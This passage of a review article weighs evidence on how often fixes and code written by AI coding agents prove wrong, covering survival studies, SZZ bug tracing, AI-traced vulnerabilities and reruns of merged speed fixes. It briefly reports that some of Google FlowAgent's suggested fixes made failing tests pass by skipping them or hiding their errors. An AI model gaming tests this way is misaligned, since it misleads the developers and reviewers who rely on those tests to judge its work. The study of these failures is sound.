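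For example, a model might recognize 80% of repairs and mislabel 10% of other commits as repairs. If it labels 31% of all commits as repairs, the true share is 30%. The study applied the same method to four categories.

After this correction, about a quarter of the commits that modified each group's code were corrective:

| Code written by | Corrective share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | 24.4% | 19.5% to 29.3% |
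| The other four agents | 24.0% | 19.8% to 27.6% |
| Humans | 23.6% | 20.6% to 26.7% |

The shares are nearly equal, though each interval is wide enough to allow a difference of several points. In the 618 commits labelled by hand, 28.1% of the changes to the other four agents' code were corrective, compared with 21.1% for human code. The models' labels showed a similar gap in those commits but none in the thousands without hand labels, so the gap was probably an accident of the sample.

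These figures seem to conflict with Xia and Miller's finding that agent lines receive corrective changes at a 49% higher rate. When Rahman and colleagues repeated that analysis on their own data, the direction of the result depended on which labels they used. The hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 with keyword labels, meaning a lower repair rate for agent code, and 1.37 with the models' labels, meaning a higher one. Neither ratio was clearly different from 1 (p = 0.22 and 0.14).

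The difference between hazard ratios of 0.68 and 1.37 is surprising, because neither labelling method showed a large gap between the groups in the share of corrective commits. The likely reason is that the hazard ratio is calculated from lines rather than commits. Relabelling one commit that rewrites 2,000 of an agent's lines barely changes the share of corrective commits but can change the hazard ratio a lot. A few large commits with disputed labels could therefore reverse the result.

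Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that Xia and Miller's finding depends on the labeller. It does, but the result based on the models' labels deserves more trust than the one based on keyword rules, because the models agree with human labellers far more often. The model-based result, 1.37, is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49, so the repeat analysis weakly supports the idea that agent-written lines need more repair.

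Xia and Miller's labels may also be better than the keyword rules that Rahman and colleagues tested. Xia and Miller's program had a kappa of 0.94 with one author's labels, much higher than the 0.68 between two people in the other study. Clearer categories could explain the difference. The author and the program could also both have relied on prefixes such as "fix:", in which case they would agree even when the prefix was misleading.

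Gurov sorts changes by size instead of using commit messages. About a quarter of lines disappeared when their whole file was deleted or when an edit removed more than 20 lines from it. Another fifth changed in smaller edits. The large deletions usually reflect a decision about a feature or a module, so they are weak evidence of whether any one line was correct. In Rahman and colleagues' data, deleted files also account for 29.2% of the modifications to Devin's lines and 27.8% of those to human lines.

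Small edits are a more promising place to look for faults, but many of them aren't repairs either. Gurov read 40 lines that a model had rated as likely to change. Developers had revised 22 of them within a year, mostly with minor follow-ups such as renaming a label.

### The other designs on the same data

Rahman and colleagues also repeated the designs of four other studies as closely as their data allowed.

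| Study | Original result | Result on the shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Human code lasts slightly longer than every agent's | After three weeks, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin have fewer lines intact than humans; Codex and Copilot have more |
| Kraishan | Claude Code has the lowest churn | Codex and Copilot have the lowest churn |
| *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* | Humans make 83% of later commits to agents' files | Humans make 88% |
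| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Agent merges need a follow-up fix more often | No clear difference in how often people modify a PR within 30 days |

The first two results changed again when the researchers compared agents with humans in the same repositories. Copilot's lines then lasted longer than human lines, and the other agents' lines showed no difference. The last row is not a real test of the original finding, because most modifications aren't fixes.

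The finding that humans do most of the maintenance was much more stable. Humans made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code, and they remained in the majority whether the researchers counted commits, lines or PRs, and whether they looked at a week, a month or the whole period. Within 30 days, agents opened 25.5% of the follow-up PRs to Devin's code and 13.3% of those to the other four agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents made most of the verified fixes to their own merges, but fixes are only a small part of follow-up work, so both results could be right.

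Some of the agents' follow-up changes continue the original task. Devin typically modified its own lines 2.8 days after merge, and in 14 of the 20 cases that the first author read, it was continuing the same work or moving on to the next of several similar PRs. Copilot typically modified its own lines after 42 days, and it was continuing the original work in only 6 of 20 cases. A quick second change by Devin is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer missed a fault in the first.

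### What the data can and can't detect

Under nearly every method, people modified code from the four agents other than Devin (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) no sooner than human code. Of the 44 hazard ratios for this group, 42 were below 1, and the two exceptions both came from counting blocks of lines with the unreliable line-number tracker. Copilot accounts for most of the effect. Its lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95) compared with human lines in the same repositories, while the intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1.

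The study found no reliable difference between how often people modified Devin's lines and human lines. But with only 31 shared repositories, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if people modified Devin's lines at less than 0.32 times or more than 3.13 times the rate for human lines. It would probably have missed even a doubling of that rate.

The other four agents share 128 repositories with human code, which narrows these limits to 0.63 and 1.58. Xia and Miller's estimate of 1.49 for corrective changes falls between them. An analysis of these data would therefore often miss an increase of that size even if it counted every modification, and would miss it more often if it counted only corrective commits, which were about a quarter of the modifying commits. Rahman and colleagues found no clear result when they repeated the analysis, but this is weak evidence against a real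 increase.

For future studies, Rahman and colleagues offer a ten-point checklist. It asks researchers to:

- track lines by identity and check each modification in the code changes
- remove copied and generated files, and report results both per line and per PR
- separate cosmetic edits from structural ones
- test the labels for corrective changes against a sample labelled by people
- compare code within repositories and report the smallest difference the study could detect
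- cluster errors by repository
- show how the length of follow-up changes which PRs the study includes
- state who made the later changes and how the study identified them
- check whether the difference between agents and humans changes over time
- publish a full specification curve instead of a single result.

Following the checklist would make survival studies easier to compare, but it wouldn't solve the shortage of repositories that contain code from both agents and people. To detect a moderate difference in repairs, researchers need many more of these repositories, since more lines from the same few projects would add little information.

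## Can a later bug be traced to the fix that caused it?

A survival study can show that someone repaired a line, but that line isn't always the source of the bug. To find the source, researchers use SZZ, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It starts from a bug-fixing commit and traces the lines changed there back to the commit that introduced them. If a correct trace leads to a merged fix, the project accepted a fix that caused a new bug.

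### SZZ on a history of four commits

Suppose a web shop has a page of customer reviews with this history:

| Commit | Author | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Creates the page, with the title "Reviews" and the line `return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)` |
| 2 | Agent | Fixes a crash on products without ratings by changing the line to `return sum(ratings) / max(len(ratings), 1)` |
| 3 | Developer | Renames `ratings` to `scores` |
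| 4 | Developer | Fixes bug report #12, "New products show zero stars", by changing the line to `return sum(scores) / len(scores) if scores else None`, and changes the title to "Customer reviews" |

The agent's fix stopped the crash by preventing the division by zero. But it also gave every unrated product an average of zero stars, so a correct trace should end at commit 2.

1. **Find the bug-fixing commit.** Commit 4 mentions report #12, which the project has labelled as a bug.
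2. **Take the lines it deleted or changed.** These are the title and the `return` line.
3. **Blame them.** In the version just before commit 4, `git blame` gives commit 1 for the title and commit 3 for the `return` line, since the renaming touched that line last.
4. **Filter the suspects.** The title has nothing to do with the stars, so commit 1 drops out. Commit 3 only changed a name, so the search moves on to the line's previous version, which came from commit 2.
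5. **Name the culprit.** Only commit 2 remains.

Basic SZZ skips most of the fourth step. It would flag commits 1 and 3, neither of which caused the bug, and miss the agent's fix. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* describes several versions that add filters. AG-SZZ ignores cosmetic changes, such as whitespace edits, and RA-SZZ ignores refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does. R-SZZ keeps only the most recent candidate commit, and L-SZZ keeps only the one that changed the most lines. Without a refactoring filter, R-SZZ would choose commit 3 here and L-SZZ would choose commit 1.

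### How often the trace is wrong

SZZ can give a wrong result because the reported "bug" may not be a bug. Rahman and colleagues cite research that found a third of bug reports were misclassified. If a feature request is mislabelled as a bug, SZZ will still identify an earlier commit as the cause, as long as the commit that closed the request deleted a line.

The list of changed lines also depends on the algorithm used to compare versions of a file. Git stores the versions and works out the edits by comparing them, and more than one list of edits can be valid. If a developer swaps two functions, one algorithm may show the first as deleted and added again below the second, while another may show the second as deleted and added again above the first. SZZ would then trace the bug to different lines. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which the choice of algorithm alone changed SZZ's output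 for 6% to 13% of bug-fixing commits. When two outputs differ, at least one must be partly wrong, but this range is not SZZ's error rate.

Developers also often fix a bug and do other work in the same commit, like the new title in commit 4. Each unrelated line can lead SZZ to flag the wrong change. Refactorings can too, but *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* reports that they make up only 6.5% of the changes SZZ wrongly flags, so filtering them out leaves most of the false alarms.

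Some bugs have no single origin. In *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a case study of one company's defects, the engineer who had fixed a defect was easy to identify because the company's issue tracker recorded the name. Finding who had made the error was usually much harder, since it could have spread through several changes by several people. The researchers used Claude to reconstruct the chain of events from change sets and file histories.

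To measure SZZ's accuracy, researchers need bugs whose origins are already known. Rosa and colleagues collected bug fixes in which the developer had named the commit that introduced the bug. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* tested eleven methods on 79 of these fixes, all involving Java code, from 70 repositories. It scored them by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of named commits that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of true origins that the method finds):

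$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The best existing method, Simple-SZZ-Agent, has an F1 of 0.696, about what a method would score if 70% of the commits it named were correct and it found 70% of the true origins. It uses a language model to choose among earlier commits to the files that the fix changed. Claude Code scored 0.771 with only the repository, the fix and a short prompt. In about 80% of runs, it read the list of past commits before looking at individual changes, and used the commit messages to decide which ones to inspect. In the web shop example, a message about a crash on products without ratings would stand out to anyone asking why those products show zero stars.

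The researchers then studied Claude Code's failures and found that some of the developers' answers were wrong or ambiguous. After they repaired the dataset, Claude Code's F1 rose to 0.938. However, corrections that start from one method's failures tend to favour that method.

They also found clues to the answers in the original test's commit messages. All 79 messages contained the identifier of the commit that caused the bug, and 32 also contained other clues, such as a description of the change that caused it. The researchers removed both. Earlier studies had hidden only the identifiers, so their scores for methods that read commit messages may be somewhat too high.

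Even the corrected score probably overstates how well tracing would work on a randomly chosen bug, because the test includes only bugs whose origin a developer knew and wrote down. Developers are less likely to do that when the cause is obscure.

### Why fixes are especially hard to trace

SZZ looks for the change that introduced a bug, so it misses fixes that are incomplete but introduce no new bug. Suppose the web shop's search page has the same division by zero as its reviews page, and the agent repairs only the reviews page. When a developer later fixes the search page, SZZ correctly traces the bug to the commit that added the faulty line. The agent's commit doesn't appear in the trace, even though the reviewer approved an incomplete fix. To catch this kind of mistake, researchers would have to look for reopened reports or a second fix for the same problem.

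Missing code causes a similar difficulty. If an agent adds a file upload function without a size limit, the later fix may only add a check, which leaves basic SZZ with no deleted line to trace. Some newer versions examine the surrounding code instead. LLM4SZZ, for example, uses a language model to pick out statements near the fix that seem related to the bug, then traces those.

This gap matters because agents often overlook requirements that nobody has written down. Patel and colleagues gave eleven models the original tasks from 212 pairs of PRs, in which the second PR had repaired a defect left by the first. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks but completed only 14.8% without the later defect, so about three quarters of the completed tasks still had it. When the researchers described the defect in advance, the success rate rose to 91.2%. These tasks don't show how often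 agents make such mistakes, because the original developer had made the same mistake in every one. But the results suggest that missing code, which is hard to trace, accounts for a good part of agents' mistakes.

SZZ can also wrongly attribute an older bug to a sound fix. Suppose the web shop's first version wrongly counted ratings that customers had deleted. The agent's fix for the crash rewrites that line but keeps the error. When someone later corrects the count, `git blame` lists the agent as the line's last author, although the bug existed before the agent's fix.

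In many cases, tests can show whether a fix caused a later bug. A researcher can run the test that came with the final repair on the code from before and after the suspected fix. If the test fails on both versions, the bug was probably there already. If it passes before and fails after, the suspected fix broke something. The method works less well for new features, because the test fails on the earlier version if the feature doesn't exist yet.

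Patel and colleagues' tests show that each defect was present after the first PR, but not that the first PR caused it. To identify the cause, they relied on maintainers' explicit statements or on SZZ, choosing the PR responsible for the most affected lines. A language model then checked the SZZ results. The first PR was a bug fix in 112 of the final 212 pairs, so fixes that introduce new defects are easy enough to find, at least in popular projects.

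Incomplete fixes and missing code lower the count of fixes blamed for later bugs, while older bugs inflate it. Nobody has measured the net effect for agents' fixes.

### Losing track of the author

Even if a bug is correctly traced to a commit, it may not be possible to tell from the commit that an agent wrote it. Khosravani and Mockus report that work by Codex and Cursor usually enters a project through squash merges, which erase the agent's mark from the history. AIDev lists 814,522 Codex PRs, but their search of commits found 843 by Codex. The search found Codex in only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev had found it.

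Commits are easy to undercount even when the agent signs them. Khosravani and Mockus combined several methods to identify Claude Code commits, and a search for Claude Code's own account finds only 3.3% of them. Most of the others name the tool only in the commit message, so a study that relies on account names would trace most of Claude Code's bugs to humans.

Researchers can recover some of the missing authorship information by finding the PR that each blamed commit came from and checking it for an agent's mark. This doesn't work when a developer removed the mark or committed the code without a PR.

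Git also doesn't record mistakes that an agent corrects before committing. *Between the Commits* (2026) looked for these in the session transcripts of a codebase written entirely by Claude. It searched for a failing test followed by an edit and a passing test, then checked whether a real bug had caused the failure. Such bugs matter for judging an agent's reliability, but they were fixed before any reviewer could accept them.

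### What tracing has found in agents' code

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) applied a standard SZZ program to merged agent and human PRs of every kind from AIDev. It treated commits as bug fixes if their messages contained words such as "fix", "fail" or "crash", and counted the PRs with at least one commit that SZZ identified as introducing a bug.

The study divided each project's period of agent use into four quarters. Agents' PRs were blamed less often than human PRs in every quarter, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last (p = 0.021). Even then, it was very small (Cramér's V of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1).

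SZZ's errors would make a real difference hard to see in such data. Suppose 5% of human PRs and 7.5% of agent PRs cause a bug, and SZZ flags 70% of the PRs that cause bugs and 5% of those that don't. It would then flag 8.3% of human PRs, more than half of them wrongly, and 9.9% of agent PRs. Agent PRs would cause bugs 50% more often than human PRs but be flagged only 20% more often.

The share of agent PRs blamed for bugs also fell from the second quarter to the third, possibly because agents or reviewers had improved, according to the study. But people had less time to find bugs in the later PRs, so the share could have fallen even if quality stayed the same.

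Khosravani and Mockus used a simpler method. For each human bug fix, they checked whether the previous commit to the same file came from an agent. They divided the share of fixes that followed an agent commit by the agent's share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 would mean agent commits come just before bug fixes as often as chance predicts. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, and the researchers read them as evidence against the idea that AI commits introduce more defects.

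They checked this shortcut against line-by-line SZZ on 357 pairs, each made up of a human bug fix and a file. The two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether an agent or a human had made the suspect change. However, line-by-line SZZ attributed the change to an agent in only 1.1% of cases, or about four, so labeling every change as human would have matched its results almost as often.

The ratio can also fall below 1 just because agents arrived late, since the published definition doesn't limit the count to fixes made after adoption. Suppose a project has 800 human commits before it adopts an agent, then 100 more from humans and 100 from the agent. The agent's share of all commits is 10%. If 30% of human commits are bug fixes, there are 240 fixes before adoption and 30 after. Even if half of those 30 follow an agent commit, that is 15 of 270, or 5.6%. The ratio is then 0.56, the same as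 Aider's, although the agent's code is no better than the human code.

If agents repair much of their own code, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, counting only human bug fixes lowers the ratio further. Neither study is therefore strong evidence against Xia and Miller's finding that lines written by agents receive more corrective changes. Their comparison at least accounts for how long each line had been in the project.

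### Vulnerabilities traced to AI-written commits

Security flaws are easier to trace than ordinary bugs because they often have a public record. A serious flaw usually gets a CVE number in a shared catalogue and an advisory, which describes the problem and the affected versions. Many advisories also link to the commit that fixed the flaw. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) describes V-SZZ, a version of SZZ adapted to trace security flaws.

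Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of vulnerabilities that the lab has traced to AI-written code. According to its description of the method, the tracker first finds the commit that fixed each flaw and uses a language model to identify what went wrong and which files matter. It then runs `git blame` on those files and checks the blamed commits for signatures of 40 AI tools, such as a bot's email address or a line that credits the tool as co-author. Finally, it uses a language model to assess whether each matching commit introduced the flaw, and drops the case if all of them are rated unrelated or unlikely to be the cause.

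The final check should remove many of the false attributions that blame alone would produce. But the lab acknowledges that the model may misclassify borderline cases, and it reports no measured error rate. Even in a signed commit, a person may have written the vulnerable line.

By 24 March 2026, the tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Only 24% of the advisories, or about 11,200, had a fix that a trace could start from. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the advisories with such a fix and 0.17% of all advisories.

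Neither percentage is an estimate of how many vulnerabilities AI causes. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, called an earlier count of 74 a lower bound, because the absence of an AI signature doesn't mean that a human wrote the code. OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects AI agents to chat apps, had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written. Most traces of AI were gone, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases, or about one in fifteen if AI wrote all of the vulnerable code.

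The count has grown quickly. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 cases in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives monthly counts of 6 for January, 15 for February and 35 for March.

This doesn't necessarily mean that AI-written code became more dangerous, because developers were also using agents more and people were publishing far more advisories about all software. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,492 GitHub-reviewed advisories published in 2026 up to 23 September, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 in each of the previous three years, so the monthly rate had roughly quadrupled. The ranking of tools is no more reliable than the trend. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, but Zhao attributes this partly to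 their clear signatures.

The tracker covers vulnerable code of every kind, including new features. Segal and colleagues looked more directly at fixes, because they searched for signs of agents in the commits that advisories link to, which are often the repairs. They found commits with direct credit to an agent in 448 advisories. Another 21 had only weaker evidence, such as a file of agent instructions in the repository. They discarded 29 more because their program had mistaken a person's name for an agent's.

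Of the 469 remaining advisories, 249 described flaws of high or critical severity, so agents are already helping to repair serious vulnerabilities. The study measured agents' involvement and how quickly GitHub reviewed the advisories, but not whether the repairs worked. Researchers could use these commits to study wrong fixes by checking whether later advisories describe the same flaw or a new one in the repaired code.

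### Three individual cases

One mistake the tracker lists in released software was in OpenClaw's Synology Chat plugin, which can restrict access to a list of approved users. If the list was empty, the plugin let everyone in instead of no one, so outsiders could give instructions to someone's AI agent. The tracker attributes the code to Claude Code.

The advisory lists only versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23 as affected. This supports the trace, because it suggests that the fault entered with 2026.2.22 and was not an older one that Claude Code happened to touch. The same release also fixed a different flaw, in the plugin for the chat app Feishu. That plugin had checked users' display names instead of their fixed IDs, so anyone could get past the check by copying an approved person's name. The advisories don't link this fix to the fault in the other plugin.

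Another entry concerns pdfme, a library for creating PDF files. A small compressed section of a PDF could expand so much that the program ran out of memory. The tracker traced the flaw to Devin, which also wrote the large pdfme PR that people left almost unmodified in Rahman and colleagues' data. The flaw may or may not have come from that PR, but unmodified code can look like a success only because nobody has noticed its defects.

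The tracker also attributes to Devin a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that many small devices use. An attacker with physical access to certain chips could disturb a calculation at the right moment and expose a secret key. The code lacked adequate protection against tampering, but the description doesn't say that it gave wrong results in normal use. A reviewer who checked only whether the encryption worked could reasonably have approved it.

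Cases like these prove that projects have released machine-written code with serious flaws, and they show which checks might have caught those flaws. They can't show how often this happens or whether humans would have done better, because the list includes only cases where something went wrong. The entries also don't establish that a reviewer failed, since they identify the flaw and the tool but not who read the code before release, what that person knew or how anyone later noticed the problem.

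Patel and colleagues' account of a Pytest regression is closer to complete. They explain what the reviewers overlooked about conda environments and how the fault was discovered. Users reported widespread breakage, which led to an urgent discussion that included a conda maintainer. But they don't say that an agent wrote the change.

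## How many merged fixes prove wrong when they are checked again?

People can trace a bug only after someone notices it, and some wrong fixes cause no obvious symptoms. In wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio on web pages, zooming in on a spectrogram made the program recompute its frequencies. Codex wrote a fix to store the frequencies for reuse, and the project merged it. But the new code checks a field that nothing fills in, so the program still recomputes the frequencies whenever it draws decoded audio. Users have little reason to complain, because the picture looks right and appears no more slowly than before. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the mistake, which is visible in the code.

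Researchers who recheck merged fixes can find faults like this one without waiting for a revert or a repair. If they choose the fixes at random, they can also estimate the proportion of merged fixes that are wrong, called the defect share. But they first have to decide what counts as wrong, and studies use very different standards.

### What counts as proof

Suppose a user reports that a program drops the last row when it exports a table, and the project merges an agent's fix. The simplest recheck is to export a table with the merged code. If the row is still missing, the fix failed.

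A test automates this and can also cover cases the report didn't mention, such as an empty table. But a test can be unfair. Shen and colleagues found some that required a helper name that wasn't mentioned.

To check a fix meant to make a program faster, researchers have to time the program, because slow code usually passes the same tests as fast code. Run times vary, so they have to run the program many times with and without the fix, under the same conditions.

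Experts can also read a fix and judge whether it is right. They may notice faults that no test covers, as in wavesurfer.js, but they also make mistakes, especially with unfamiliar code.

A static analysis warning is the weakest evidence that a fix is defective. The tool checks for patterns that often cause trouble, but not whether the fix does what it was meant to do. It might miss a fix that drops the first row instead of the last, and give several warnings about a correct fix because of an unused variable and some repeated text.

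### Warnings in merged bug fixes

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) applied static analysis to bug fixes alone. They ran SonarQube on the code just before and just after the merge of each of the 1,210 merged fixes to Python projects in AIDev's curated subset, to see which issues were new.

| Agent | Merged fixes | Fixes with a new issue | New issues | New issues classed as bugs |
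|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 949 | 125 (13.2%) | 456 | 24 |
| GitHub Copilot | 106 | 22 (20.8%) | 235 | 4 |
| Devin | 100 | 26 (26.0%) | 99 | 3 |
| Cursor | 40 | 9 (22.5%) | 331 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 8 (53.3%) | 69 | 17 |
| All | 1,210 | 190 (15.7%) | 1,190 | 48 |

SonarQube classed 1,059 of these issues (89%) as code smells, which are signs that code will be hard to maintain, such as long functions with many branches. Another 83 were security hotspots, which are pieces of code that a person should check for risks. Only 48 were bugs. Claude Code's 17 bugs came from at most eight PRs and the other 31 bugs from at most 31, so at most 39 of the 1,210 fixes (3.2%) received a bug warning. Nearly half of the bug warnings were for function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which normally crash a Python program when it reaches them.

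The differences between agents are weak evidence about their quality. Claude Code's 53.3% comes from only 15 PRs, and a single Cursor PR produced 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. Larger changes also have more lines where issues can occur, and when Cynthia and colleagues divided the number of issues by the number of changed lines, the agents no longer differed significantly.

The study didn't compare these fixes with human-written ones, so 15.7% could be better or worse than the figure for people in the same projects. Nor does 15.7% estimate how many fixes were wrong, because SonarQube can't detect whether the original bug is gone, and most of what it flagged is unrelated to whether the fix works.

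In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar but much larger analysis and then followed the issues over time. They covered 302,579 commits of every kind, not only fixes, by five AI assistants in 6,299 repositories. Of these commits, 9.1% introduced at least one issue, and 89.3% of the issues were again code smells. Correctness issues, such as using a variable that doesn't exist, appeared in 1,650 commits, or 0.5%.

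Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and judged 85.9% of them real, but a real issue can still be trivial, such as an unused variable.

Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the newest version of the project. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). If developers were steadily fixing issues, fewer of the old ones should remain. Perhaps developers remove most issues soon after the commit or not at all. The pattern may also arise because the researchers collected commits from all branches, including work that projects may never have merged. An issue on an abandoned branch would be absent from the newest version even though nobody fixed it.

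Static analysis can still find some serious faults long before they show up in a project's history. In Firecrawl, a tool for extracting data from websites, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, so the program would crash when it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days, but static analysis can detect this kind of error as soon as the code is written.

### Rerunning fixes for speed

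Qi and colleagues ran merged code themselves, which is a much more demanding check. They identified 1,262 agent PRs that aimed to make a program faster or less wasteful, and projects had merged 625 of them. From the merged PRs that also changed a test, they picked 30 that they could run reliably and without a network, database or graphics processor.

For each fix, they built the project as it stood before and after, and ran the same operation on both versions at three sizes. The smallest was the size in the PR's own test, and the largest was usually far bigger. They ran each version 12 times at each size, alternating between the two. A fix passed if, at the largest size, it improved performance by at least 5%, the difference was statistically clear, and the improvement matched or exceeded any speed-up promised in the PR.

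Eighteen of the 30 fixes passed when checked again. Another three made the program faster, but by less than claimed. The remaining nine brought no clear gain, and three of those made the program slower.

The result can also depend on the size of the input. In java-util, a Java library, an agent replaced a simple search through a list of keys with a more sophisticated one. The new search was 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys, but 9% slower with the four keys in the PR's own test.

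The tests that came with these fixes would rarely have caught a failure. In 28 cases the tests could also run on the old code, and in 17 of those they passed, so they couldn't show that the fix worked. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance-related reason.

The time limit in a test is often too generous. In a PR to Rsbuild, a tool for building web applications, Copilot added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code did in about 0.04 milliseconds. The code could become 2,000 times slower and still pass. Devin added a better test to Cal.com, a scheduling program. It allowed two seconds for a job that took the old code about six, so it would at least fail if someone restored the old code.

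The researchers also checked whether the fixes had changed anything besides speed. They generated tests for every changed line and compared the results before and after the merge. The results differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten cases the difference was intentional or harmless. In the other 14, the fix changed the program's behaviour in a way the PR didn't mention, and in ten of those the merged code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function should handle.

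The java-util search, for instance, could miss a key if someone had added the keys in descending order. Another project's rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active.

Between 10 and 19 of the 30 fixes (33% to 63%) were wrong, counting any that brought no clear gain or broke an intended use. The exact number depends on how many did both. By comparison, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified a follow-up fix within 30 days for only 4.5% of agent merges of all kinds. One likely reason for the gap is that many of these faults appear only with unusual inputs, so a project could run for months before anyone noticed them.

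The sample is too selective to show what share of agents' fixes are defective in general. Qi and colleagues chose small, self-contained changes because they were easier to run, and note that the gains from such changes are easily lost within the rest of a program. The fixes were also meant to improve speed, and agents may do better or worse at repairing crashes.

Qi and colleagues also reran 23 fixes that projects had rejected. The promised speed-up held in six, held partly in four and failed in 13. Rechecking both merged and rejected fixes could in principle let researchers estimate the false-acceptance rate in real projects, but these two samples aren't comparable. The rejected fixes all came with a measurement in the pull request, while only ten of the merged ones promised a specific gain. Each rejected fix also ran only three times per version, and in 16 of the 23 cases an AI agent devised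 the task. The researchers rightly decline to compare the two groups.

### Repair tools inside companies

Companies that use repair tools could track accepted fixes more easily than outside researchers can, but their published results mostly treat acceptance as success. When Facebook announced SapFix, which writes patches for bugs found by automated testing, it gave as evidence that engineers had accepted patches and the company had put them into production. Another Facebook tool, Getafix, suggests repairs for static-analysis warnings during code review, according to *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020).

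*Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) also takes a merge as proof of a patch's quality. Repairnator was a bot that watched open-source Java projects for failing tests, and in the first half of 2018 it wrote 102 patches. The researchers proposed 12 of them, using a fake human name so that developers wouldn't judge them more harshly, and projects merged five. The first developer to merge one replied, "I thought I already fixed this", and guessed that the earlier fix was somewhere else. The patch may well have been correct, but the developer doesn't seem to have worked out why it was needed.

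Google's FlowAgent suggests a fix when tests fail on a change that a developer hasn't merged yet. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) reports 295,508 suggestions, of which developers accepted 28,554 (9.7%). In a separate evaluation, three experienced developers judged that the agent had produced accurate fixes for 67.18% of a sample of test failures, though they didn't own the code and may have misjudged some fixes. Accepted fixes are probably accurate more often, since developers rejected some obviously bad ones, including some that made the test pass by skipping it or hiding its error.

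Meta checks fixes after it merges them. In three months of 2025, its Engineering Agent proposed 1,589 fixes for failing tests and engineers merged 405, according to *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025). After each merge, Meta confirms that the test no longer fails in the main code. This can show whether the fix works alongside other people's recent changes. But each patch already had to pass the same test before anyone reviewed it, so the check can't reveal a fault that the test doesn't cover.

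Meta also used an AI judge to screen out bad patches before review, but the judge's approval was weak evidence that a patch was good. Engineers had labelled 244 of the agent's patches and found 187 unacceptable. The judge rejected 72 of these and accepted the other 115, a false-acceptance rate of 61%. Some of the 115 may have worked, since engineers could also object to a patch's style.

Meta's experience also shows why a recheck can be unfair to reviewers. Engineers sometimes merged a fix that they knew wasn't ideal because it was better than the existing code. Auditors might later call it incomplete, although nobody had mistaken it for a complete fix. In another case, an engineer first thought the agent was foolish to disable part of a test, but the agent was right, because an earlier change had deliberately switched off the function being tested.

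Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the task. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system at WhatsApp that repaired static-analysis warnings. Developers accepted 9% of its repairs for one kind of Android warning and 100% for one kind of iPhone warning, though the iPhone figure is based on only 15 repairs. According to *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (2023), 11 developers at Bloomberg tried a repair tool and accepted 74.56% of its suggestions, either directly or after changing them. Some worried that such easy fixes would encourage over-reliance.

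### How often human fixes are wrong

People get many fixes wrong too. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, the share was 39%.

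The developers and reviewers of the incorrect fixes usually didn't know the code well. In 27% of cases, the developer had never worked on the affected files. Repairing a bad fix can also go wrong. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines cases where the fix for one regression introduced another.

There is less evidence on human fixes for speed. Qi and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which 16% of 98 JavaScript optimizations made the program slower in at least one JavaScript engine. Of the 30 agent fixes that Qi and colleagues reran, eight were slower at one or more of the three task sizes. The figures aren't comparable because the 2016 study varied the engine, while Qi and colleagues varied the task size.

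None of these human rates shows whether agents do better or worse than people. Yin and colleagues counted faults that had already hurt users, in operating systems, where bugs can be very hard to fix, while Qi and colleagues looked for faults that may never have hurt anyone, in much simpler changes. A fair comparison would apply the same checks to human and agent fixes from the same projects, ideally without telling the checkers who wrote each fix.

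### Estimating the faults that both checks missed

Every check misses some faults, but researchers can compare two checks of the same fixes to estimate how many faults both checks missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

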